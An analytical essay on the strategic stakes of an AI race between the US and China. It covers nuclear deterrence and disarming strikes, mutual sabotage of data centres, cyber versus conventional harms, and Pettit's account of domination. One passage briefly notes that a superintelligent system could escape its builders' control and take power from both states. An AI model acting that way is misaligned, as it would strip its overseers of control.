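Suppose the victim has 300 warheads. To reach its target, each one has to survive the first strike, receive a launch order and get past the attacker's defences. If the chances of these are 5%, 50% and 10% respectively, each warhead has a 0.25% chance of arriving. The table shows the results for other chances, assuming that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

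| Chance that each warhead arrives | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.25% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.003% | 0.01 | 1% |

If the attacker stopped 99.9% of the warheads, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of losing a city. To reduce that chance to one in 100, it would have to let through no more than about one warhead in 30,000.

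*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must have to gain before a first strike is worthwhile:

$$V = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the chance that the strike prevents all retaliation, $D$ is the damage if it doesn't, and $I$ is the cost of the attack itself. If $I$ is small and each warhead has a 1% chance of arriving, the strike is worthwhile for the attacker only if the prize is worth at least about 19 times the damage. If that chance is 0.1%, the prize needs to be worth only about a third of the damage. Deterrence could therefore stay strong while an attacker's systems became very good, then weaken quickly as they became nearly perfect.

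Real warheads don't succeed or fail independently. If all 300 depended on one communications link with a 0.1% chance of surviving, either all of them would arrive or none would. The average number of arrivals would still be 0.3, but the chance of any retaliation would be only 0.1% instead of 26%. A country can avoid this weakness by using several kinds of weapon and several ways of sending orders.

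One mistake by the attacker can also weaken its defence against every warhead at once. Suppose it expects each of 300 warheads to have a 0.1% chance of arriving, but there is a 5% chance that decoys have fooled its whole tracking system, which would raise each warhead's chance to 20%. The average number of arrivals then rises from 0.3 to about 3.3, and nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the decoys worked.

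The attacker could rehearse parts of the strike but could never test the whole plan against the real arsenal. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds that thousands of uncertain steps would all go right the first time. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A cautious president would want proof, which only going to war could fully provide.

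### The case that deterrence will survive

Fearon argues more broadly that the defender can keep making its deterrent harder to overcome. It can build decoys, hide more weapons or move submarines into large lakes, where enemy navies can't follow. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat these measures, but he thinks the country would then probably have several more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

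He also uses North Korea to show how little power a state needs to avoid domination. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up. If AI made China vastly richer than the United States, the Americans could still protect their own territory with nuclear weapons.

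Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that a first strike that was 95% effective would change little, because the surviving 5% could do terrible damage. They also note that the United States had a real advantage from the 1960s to the 1980s, when its navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Iceland. The United States still didn't attack, and to succeed it would have had to destroy the rest of the Soviet arsenal too. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming paper by Coates also concludes that a decisive strategic advantage is unlikely, because so many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

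AI can also help the side hiding its nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute imagines underwater drones that imitate missile submarines, and fake images inserted into an enemy's satellite feeds. Predictions that deterrence is about to fail predate modern AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and repeated the warning 17 years later.

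### Replies based on cost and speed

Pimpale argues that deterrence has survived mainly because a disarming strike costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country under attack can overwhelm the attacker's missile defenses for much less than those defenses cost. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the attacker would have the advantage.

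The switch in this example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware only about ten times cheaper. The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold saving may be optimistic. Research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so costs would fall only two- or threefold even if AI did all of that work for free. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks parts could become much cheaper, because an instrument that costs over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

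The argument from speed is stronger. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and warns that automated military research could make it advance too fast for them to do so. Defences can take a long time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine, which shipyards began building in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031.

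But the attacker would also have to build huge numbers of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, and its rivals would see many of them being launched. A cyberattack could come with much less warning, but its effects may be temporary, as Fearon argues. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open a "window of vulnerability" before a defender has adapted. But they think armed forces would take much longer to test and adopt a breakthrough than AI would take to produce it.

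Most of this debate is about the United States disarming China or Russia. China disarming the United States would harm a democracy, but it looks harder to do. American submarines are quieter than the Soviet ones that the US Navy tracked, and they sail straight into open ocean from two coasts. China would have an advantage in manufacturing drones and interceptors, but it would first need a large AI lead despite its shortage of chips. A successful Chinese strike therefore looks very unlikely in the next decade unless AI progress is explosive and China is well ahead when it happens. Britain is more exposed, because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

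### Democracies without nuclear weapons

Most democracies have no second-strike capability, so a rival would need only subnuclear dominance to dominate countries such as Taiwan, Japan or Germany, provided that no nuclear-armed ally stepped in. Fearon's reassurance doesn't extend to these countries, because he expects AI to make armed forces better at taking land from opponents without nuclear weapons. He guesses, though, that AI will help defenders more once both sides have it. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that even a country that can't retaliate may doubt that a rival would carry out a nuclear threat, so explicit threats may add little to the danger.

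Many of these democracies rely on an American promise to defend them, and keeping that promise may expose American cities to attack. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker. Beijing may care more about Taiwan than Washington does, so a moderate Chinese advantage could be enough to keep the United States out of a war. China would only have to make Washington less willing to risk nuclear war, not disarm the United States.

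An ally that doubted the American promise to defend it might build its own nuclear weapons. It might also plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons with conventional ones. South Korea already has plans to strike North Korean forces with conventional missiles. Better AI tracking could make those plans more effective, but it would also give North Korea more reason to fire first. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch nuclear weapons automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

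### The harm that fear can do

A government can act on a mistaken belief that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The most dangerous response would be a preventive attack, meant to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed such a strike on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

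Patell and Guest offer a calculation of when such an attack could seem rational. If $c$ is the harm from fighting now, $V$ is the loss from being dominated later and $p$ is the chance that the leader will use its advantage, attacking is the better choice when $p$ is greater than $c/V$. A state that thought domination would be five times as bad as war would attack once $p$ rose above 20%, even if it thought domination was unlikely.

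Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race undermine their own case. If superintelligence would bring total military dominance, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres or the factories that make their chips before the project is complete. It might hope that a limited strike wouldn't start a nuclear war. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Burdette, Mueller and colleagues, for example, titled a 2025 article "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't".

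Fear could also make an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that merely believing a rival can find hidden weapons could undermine deterrence. Rendall and colleagues expect such fears, even if unjustified, to make states quick to fire in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says they have not agreed on what that means or how to enforce it.

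Fear also encourages the race to the bottom on safety. Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same volume as Fearon, thinks that race has already begun among AI companies. The consequences would be worst if the dominance argument were right, because an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if people lost control of it. Very fast progress would also leave the least time to prevent that loss of control. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that such a system could take power from both the United States and China.

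Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks a long period of uncertainty would be more dangerous than fast, open progress, because rivals would keep misjudging each other. But her argument seems to depend mostly on openness, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and with less time to check.

Even a democracy that won the race could lose its freedom. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligent system would have unprecedented power at home, probably more than courts, elections and legislatures could restrain.

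### Sabotage, restraint and Rideout

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to prevent dominance through threats of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, others would disrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. The researchers believe this is already roughly the situation, because data centres are easy to attack. To keep deterrence stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside.

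Mutual sabotage is at least a plausible outcome. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China end up sabotaging each other even though both would gain more economically from cooperating. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of striking first to the model makes the rivalry less stable.

A threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when a rival has gone too far. In 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute doubts that there will be a similar sign of superintelligence. Without one, a state might sabotage an ordinary commercial project out of nervousness, or wait too long to act. Democracies would also have to accept that China could sabotage their companies. TIME's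 *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a general audience, puts more emphasis on American threats against rivals.

Patell and Guest instead suggest a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would try to convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if it could. Rivals would be hard to convince, because even a state that planned to dominate them would gladly make promises and spend money to look peaceful. It would gain so much if nobody attacked it first. Measures that penalized aggression or made it harder would be more convincing. For example, the United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word, or train its AI to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Rivals would still have to check that it had no secret AI system without these limits.

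Patell and Guest think restraint could work better when rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. But they are writing about American restraint. If China were ahead, democracies would need the same assurances from a far more secretive government and could do little to compel it to give them.

The Rideout strategy of Frelinger and Mueller depends less on what the rival says or intends. The United States would make the AI industry more resilient. It would also develop ways to counter an enemy's new AI-based weapons, regardless of who reached artificial general intelligence first. For nuclear forces, such an approach could mean more decoys, better-protected command systems and backup ways to send orders. Some of these would be much quicker to provide than a new submarine.

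Rideout would not slow the race or make AI easier to control. It could also fail if new weapons arrived faster than any defence, which is when the other two strategies would matter most. But unlike sabotage, it doesn't require anyone to identify when a rival has gone too far. A country that felt able to survive a rival's breakthrough would also have less reason to attack first.

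## How these harms compare with conventional military threats

Of the harms that might follow from losing the AI race, a rival able to disarm nuclear powers would be the most damaging and the least likely. Election propaganda is almost certain, but it often achieves little. Because these harms differ so much in likelihood and severity, comparing them with a conventional war requires several measures.

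Deaths and economic loss are the easiest harms to count. A country loses self-government to the extent that outsiders, rather than its own citizens, control what its state does. The comparison also depends on how likely each harm is, how fully the country could recover and how much warning it would get. Deterrence depends partly on attribution, or establishing who was responsible, because a threat to retaliate deters only attackers who expect to be identified.

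Remler sorts the dangers of Chinese AI into kinetic, cognitive and economic-technological ones. These groups are too broad to judge severity by, because the kinetic group includes both hacking and invasion.

### Seven harms side by side

The table gives ratings for one serious example of each harm over the next ten years, assuming that a rival leads in the kind of AI relevant to that harm. The ratings are rough judgements.

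| | Election interference | Information control | Cyber disruption | Dependence | Coercion | Conventional war | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Covert campaign in a national election | Popular chatbot with slanted answers | Days without power or water in one region | Supplier cuts off AI that banks and hospitals use | Threat makes a government drop a policy | War over Taiwan | Rival can disarm all its opponents |
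| Deaths | Almost none | Almost none | Few, perhaps hundreds | Few | Few | Tens of thousands or more | From none to many millions |
| Economic loss | Small | Small | Billions of dollars | Billions of dollars | Depends on the demand | Trillions of dollars | Unknown |
| Loss of self-government | Large if it changes the result, otherwise small | Small and gradual | None | Small until the supplier makes demands | One policy at a time | Total for Taiwan if it loses, small for the United States | Possibly total |
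| Likelihood | Near certain | High | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Low | Very low |
| Recovery | By the next election | Over years | Within weeks | Within months or years | Once the threat fades | Partial at best | Perhaps never |
| Warning | Often months | Little, as users rarely notice | Usually none | From none to months | The threat itself | Weeks or months | Possibly very little |
| Attribution | Slow and disputed | Easy to name the company, hard to prove intent | Often slow | Easy | Easy unless the threat is only a hint | Easy | Easy |
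| Deterrence | Hard | Hard | Hard unless many people die | Easier if the supplier also needs the customer | Hard | Often works | Works only beforehand |
| Basis | Past elections and experiments | Tests of chatbots | Past attacks | One short cut-off, and Huawei | Past threats and sanctions | War games and economic models | Theory |
| Confidence | High that it happens, low on votes changed | Low on effects | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium on costs, low on likelihood | Very low |

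The most likely harms kill almost nobody. The deadliest, such as a naval invasion, are easy to trace to a government, so the victims know whom to punish.

These ratings include harm that would happen even if the rival had no lead in AI. A lead probably adds little to election interference, since Russia interferes without a leading AI laboratory. It could account for most of the harm from cyber disruption if AI let attackers disable sites faster than repair teams could restore them.

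### Why smaller attacks are more common

Smaller attacks can cost much less than military hardware. On Chen and colleagues' optimistic assumptions, a state could change 50,000 votes for less than $4 million, while one American aircraft carrier costs about $13 billion. The attacker can also deny involvement and choose a level of harm that is unlikely to start a war. Kerry Buck, a former Canadian ambassador to NATO, described this "grey zone" to a parliamentary committee and said that in Russian doctrine about two-thirds of the tools of warfare fall short of armed attack (openparliament.ca).

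Governments rarely answer cyberattacks with force. The NotPetya malware hit companies in several NATO countries in 2017, and Western governments responded with public blame, sanctions and criminal charges. In 2019, Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

States sometimes use cyber operations to avoid war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American drone, and the United States retaliated with a limited cyberattack instead of airstrikes. Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano cite this case in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They also asked 3,000 people in the United States, Russia and Israel how they would respond to a crisis between two imaginary nuclear powers. They concluded that people who could reply with cyber operations tended not to choose military force. In war games held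 between 2011 and 2016, American officials used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation.

The public also seems less willing to fight over a cyberattack. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for Good Authority, describe an experiment with almost 1,100 Americans recruited through an online labour market. When an imaginary cyberattack killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported airstrikes in return, compared with 55% after a conventional attack and 62% after a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine such a deadly cyberattack. *Responding to Uncertainty* treats the reason as unclear, because people react similarly to cyber and conventional terrorism. Still, 42% is a lot of support for bombing another country, and it would probably be higher if the attack and its victims were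 real.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans mostly wanted to respond to cyberattacks in kind but would go further as deaths and costs rose. Billions of dollars of damage justified about the same retaliation as several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). An attacker who wants to avoid a military response therefore has a strong reason not to kill anyone.

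Uncertainty about who carried out an attack protects some attackers more than others. Jardine, Porter and Shandler's *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose how to respond to various attacks. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a typical question, in which intelligence agencies might be 70% sure that China was responsible for one attack and 40% sure that Britain was responsible for another. People were less willing to retaliate when the evidence was weaker, but they gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies. Deniability may therefore protect Beijing less than it would protect a state that Americans trust.

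Many attacks also go unnoticed by the public. After Russian hackers broke into American government networks through SolarWinds software, only 48% of Americans in one poll had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about it, according to The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*.

Election interference angers people but also divides them. Tomz and Weeks (2019), in *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections*, surveyed 2,948 Americans about an imaginary presidential election. Only 5% disapproved of the foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out, compared with about 90% when it gave money to a candidate or hacked voting machines. Democrats' trust fell by 22 to 45 points when a foreign country endorsed the Republican or threatened consequences if the Republican lost, but barely changed when the same help went to the Democrat.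 Republicans reacted similarly. In the full study, *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Americans rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

Apart from the SolarWinds poll, these surveys are about hypothetical attacks, and the record of restraint comes from attacks that killed few people directly. If AI made it possible to shut down hundreds of hospitals at once, neither the surveys nor that record would reliably predict how a government would respond.

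### When a cyberattack counts as an armed attack

Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. NATO has invoked it only once, after September 11, 2001, according to the research institute CEPA. Since 2014 the alliance has accepted that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 (Prucková, *Cyber attacks and Article 5*). In 2016 NATO extended this to hybrid attacks, which combine military and non-military means such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation, but it expects the country under attack to respond first (NATO, *Countering hybrid threats*).

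In a 2021 communiqué quoted in Digital Watch's *Cyberattacks now can invoke Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, the NATO allies agreed that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack, so a series of cyberattacks could count even if no single one is severe. The allies decide case by case, and a NATO official told Pearson and Landay (2022) that the alliance would not speculate about how serious an attack would have to be.

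The larger allies disagree about when a cyber operation justifies self-defence. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that it does if it causes or imminently threatens death and destruction on the scale of an armed attack. In 2019 France's armed forces ministry also included attacks that do considerable economic damage. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force, however small. Propaganda would not meet any of these tests. Wright said that hacking an electoral system to change the result would be illegal interference, but such interference alone doesn't justify a military response.

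A vague threshold makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below it. If NATO announced that it would fight only after 100 deaths, an attacker could plan for 90. But vagueness also makes it easier for NATO's 32 governments to disagree. NATO (2021) acknowledged that the ambiguity of hybrid attacks makes fast, unanimous decisions far more difficult. In 2022, Iranian hackers disrupted the Albanian government's online services. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but cut diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

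Russia is testing how far it can go. BlackSeaNews' *Гібридні атаки РФ можуть призвести до застосування Статті 5 НАТО* reports that on December 1, 2026, a senior NATO official told reporters that hybrid attacks were increasing and that Moscow was more willing to risk lives. The official cited a drone found in Leipzig carrying military-grade munitions. In September, the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *У НАТО заговорили про статтю 5 через російські гібридні атаки* (2026) reported that the allies were discussing responses but had not agreed on using Article 5. In Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026), experts and diplomats argue that weak responses are encouraging the Kremlin to take more risks.

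The senior official said that NATO could also answer a large cyberattack with sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or troop movements, and that firm responses make a wider war less likely. The official saw no evidence that Russia's campaign had reduced support for Ukraine. If that is right, even frequent attacks below the threshold can fail to achieve their political aims.

A rival with better AI could carry out many more cyberattacks that are each too small to justify a war. Under its 2021 Brussels summit communiqué, NATO could treat them together as an armed attack, but only after investigators had traced enough of them to the same government.

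### A frequent small loss and a rare large one

An expected loss is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. The example below compares the expected yearly losses to the United States from serious cyberattacks and from a war over Taiwan. All the inputs are illustrative. The cost of a cyberattack is close to NotPetya's worldwide cost, and that of the war is close to Bloomberg's estimate of 6.6% of American GDP.

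| Illustrative input or result | Serious cyberattacks | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one | $10 billion | $2 trillion |
| Frequency without a rival lead in AI | One every two years | 1% chance a year |
| Expected yearly loss | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Frequency with a rival lead | One a year | 1.1% chance a year |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 billion | $22 billion |
| Loss that the lead adds | $5 billion a year | $2 billion a year |

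War is the bigger danger in this example whether or not the rival has a lead in AI. But the lead adds more harm through cyberattacks than through war, because it doubles the number of attacks and only slightly raises the chance of war. Someone who wanted to reduce the overall danger from China might therefore spend money on missiles, while someone worried specifically about losing the AI race might spend it on repairing software.

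Small changes can reverse that second conclusion.

| Change to one input | Added by cyberattacks | Added by war | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | $2 billion | Cyberattacks |
| The lead raises the chance of war to 1.5% | $5 billion | $10 billion | War |
| Each cyberattack costs $2 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | War |
| The lead adds only one cyberattack every ten years | $1 billion | $2 billion | War |
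| The war's cost includes the whole world's losses, $10.6 trillion | $5 billion | $10.6 billion | War |

The comparison depends most on how much an AI lead would change the chance of war. If the lead raised the annual chance from 1% to more than 1.25%, it would add more expected harm through war than through non-military means. An increase from 1% to 1.25% means one war every 80 years instead of one every 100, a difference too small to measure from history. Ranking the two harms is therefore mostly a judgement about whether an AI lead would make Beijing more willing to fight.

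Expected losses also leave out a lot of what people care about. About 3,200 American troops died in the CSIS war game. At $13 million a life, close to the figure American regulators use, those deaths would add only about 2% to the cost of the war. The calculation includes no Taiwanese, Japanese or Chinese deaths, and it assigns no value to Taiwan's democracy. It also doesn't account for the possibility that better AI would change who wins the war without making war more likely.

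Two threats can have the same expected loss even if a country could absorb one every year and the other could ruin it. A government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as people do when they insure their homes.

The two kinds of harm are also connected. An army might begin a war with cyberattacks, and small attacks can grow into a large conflict. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, warns that operations across several domains, including cyberspace and outer space, can affect both conventional and nuclear forces.

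Multiplying a loss by its yearly probability is nearly useless for assessing the threat of a rival gaining a decisive advantage. A 0.01% yearly chance of losing $100 trillion gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year, while a 0.001% chance gives $1 billion. No evidence shows which probability is closer to the truth, so the result depends entirely on the guess. The calculation also omits the dangers created by racing to prevent the loss.

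### Losing self-government without losing a war

Some political philosophers think a country can lose its freedom without being attacked. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) defines domination as being subject to another's power to interfere without your permission or control. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Interference includes taking away an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. An AI supplier that could cut off service to a country's hospitals or slant its chatbots' answers would have the power to interfere in all three ways.

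Pettit argues that a people is free only if it controls its own state and no outside power dominates that state. He suggests a "straight-talk" test for the second condition. A country passes if its representatives can speak frankly to those of other countries, without having to plead.

Suppose a rich democracy's banks, hospitals and power grid run on a rival's AI, which the rival could switch off within an hour. The rival has never done so or threatened to, but ministers always consider what it would tolerate. So they refuse to sell weapons to its enemies, turn away exiles and drop an inquiry into its companies. Elections are honest, and nobody dies or loses money.

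This country would score zero for deaths and economic loss in the comparison table. Yet its citizens can replace the government and still get the same policies, because every government fears the same shutdown. Pettit thinks dominating a state is bad because its citizens no longer fully control what it does, rather than bad in itself. Remler similarly thinks Chinese AI gives Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

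Such a loss would be hard to detect. Researchers can count threats, but they can't easily count laws that nobody proposed.

Cold War Finland is the closest real case, although Finland had fought two wars against the Soviet Union. In 1958 Moscow withdrew its ambassador and suspended trade talks because it distrusted Finland's new coalition government, which soon resigned. In 1961 the Soviet Union asked for military consultations shortly before a presidential election. The main challenger withdrew, and President Urho Kekkonen, whom Moscow preferred, stayed in office for another 20 years. Finnish newspapers and publishers often avoided criticising the Soviet Union.

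Finns lost some self-government, but conquest would have been far worse. The Soviet Union annexed neighbouring Estonia, and in March 1949 deported about 20,000 Estonians within days. Finland kept its parliament, courts and private businesses. It recovered its freedom of action when Soviet power collapsed, and joined NATO in 2023.

Whether losing self-government is as bad as losing a war depends on the war. For Taiwan, defeat would probably mean losing self-government as well as many lives, so it would be worse than having to defer to a rival. The United States could lose a war near Taiwan and still govern itself, as it did after losing in Vietnam. If it instead had to defer to Beijing for decades on trade, alliances and what its companies could publish, Americans might lose more control over their country than by losing that war, though far fewer of them would die. Deference would come closest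 to conquest if the rival could also choose the country's leaders and the country had no prospect of escaping.

### Whether ordinary influence counts

Every government considers how stronger states will react. If that alone counted as domination, the United States would already dominate most democracies. On the day of NATO's Ankara summit in July 2026, President Trump repeated his call for American control of Greenland and threatened to withdraw "all of our" soldiers from Europe, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Renewed momentum in Ankara*.

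Pettit would accept much of this. He counts economic sanctions as interference, and in his view friendly powers can dominate a country just as hostile ones can. But he excludes limits that a state accepts for itself, such as those in a treaty it signs. Persuasion and honest offers also leave a country free to refuse. Denmark and its Nordic and Baltic neighbours rely on American troops but publicly opposed Trump's demand, so they could still speak frankly.

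Norway did worse with China. After a committee in Oslo gave Liu Xiaobo the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, Beijing froze relations for six years. To restore them, Norway's government declared that it attached high importance to China's core interests and would not support actions that undermined them. Although the declaration sounds much like a supplicant's, it concerned a narrow set of issues, and Norway remained one of the freest countries in the world.

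Domination is therefore a matter of degree, and the objection is correct that AI didn't create it. An AI lead would make it worse if it let the rival interfere in more decisions with less harm to itself. Chinese companies lost some business because of China's freeze on Norway, whereas a state with much better hacking systems might punish a country with almost no harm to itself. Mutual dependence, as between Europe and the United States, reduces the danger.

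Pettit also limits what a democracy may do to avoid domination, since he does not count interfering with other peoples among a free people's liberties. *The Domination of States* disputes his view that only states that represent their citizens can object to domination from outside. It argues that dominating any state also dominates its people, because it takes away their basic power to decide how to govern themselves. If so, Chinese citizens could object to an overwhelming American lead for the same reason Americans fear a Chinese one.
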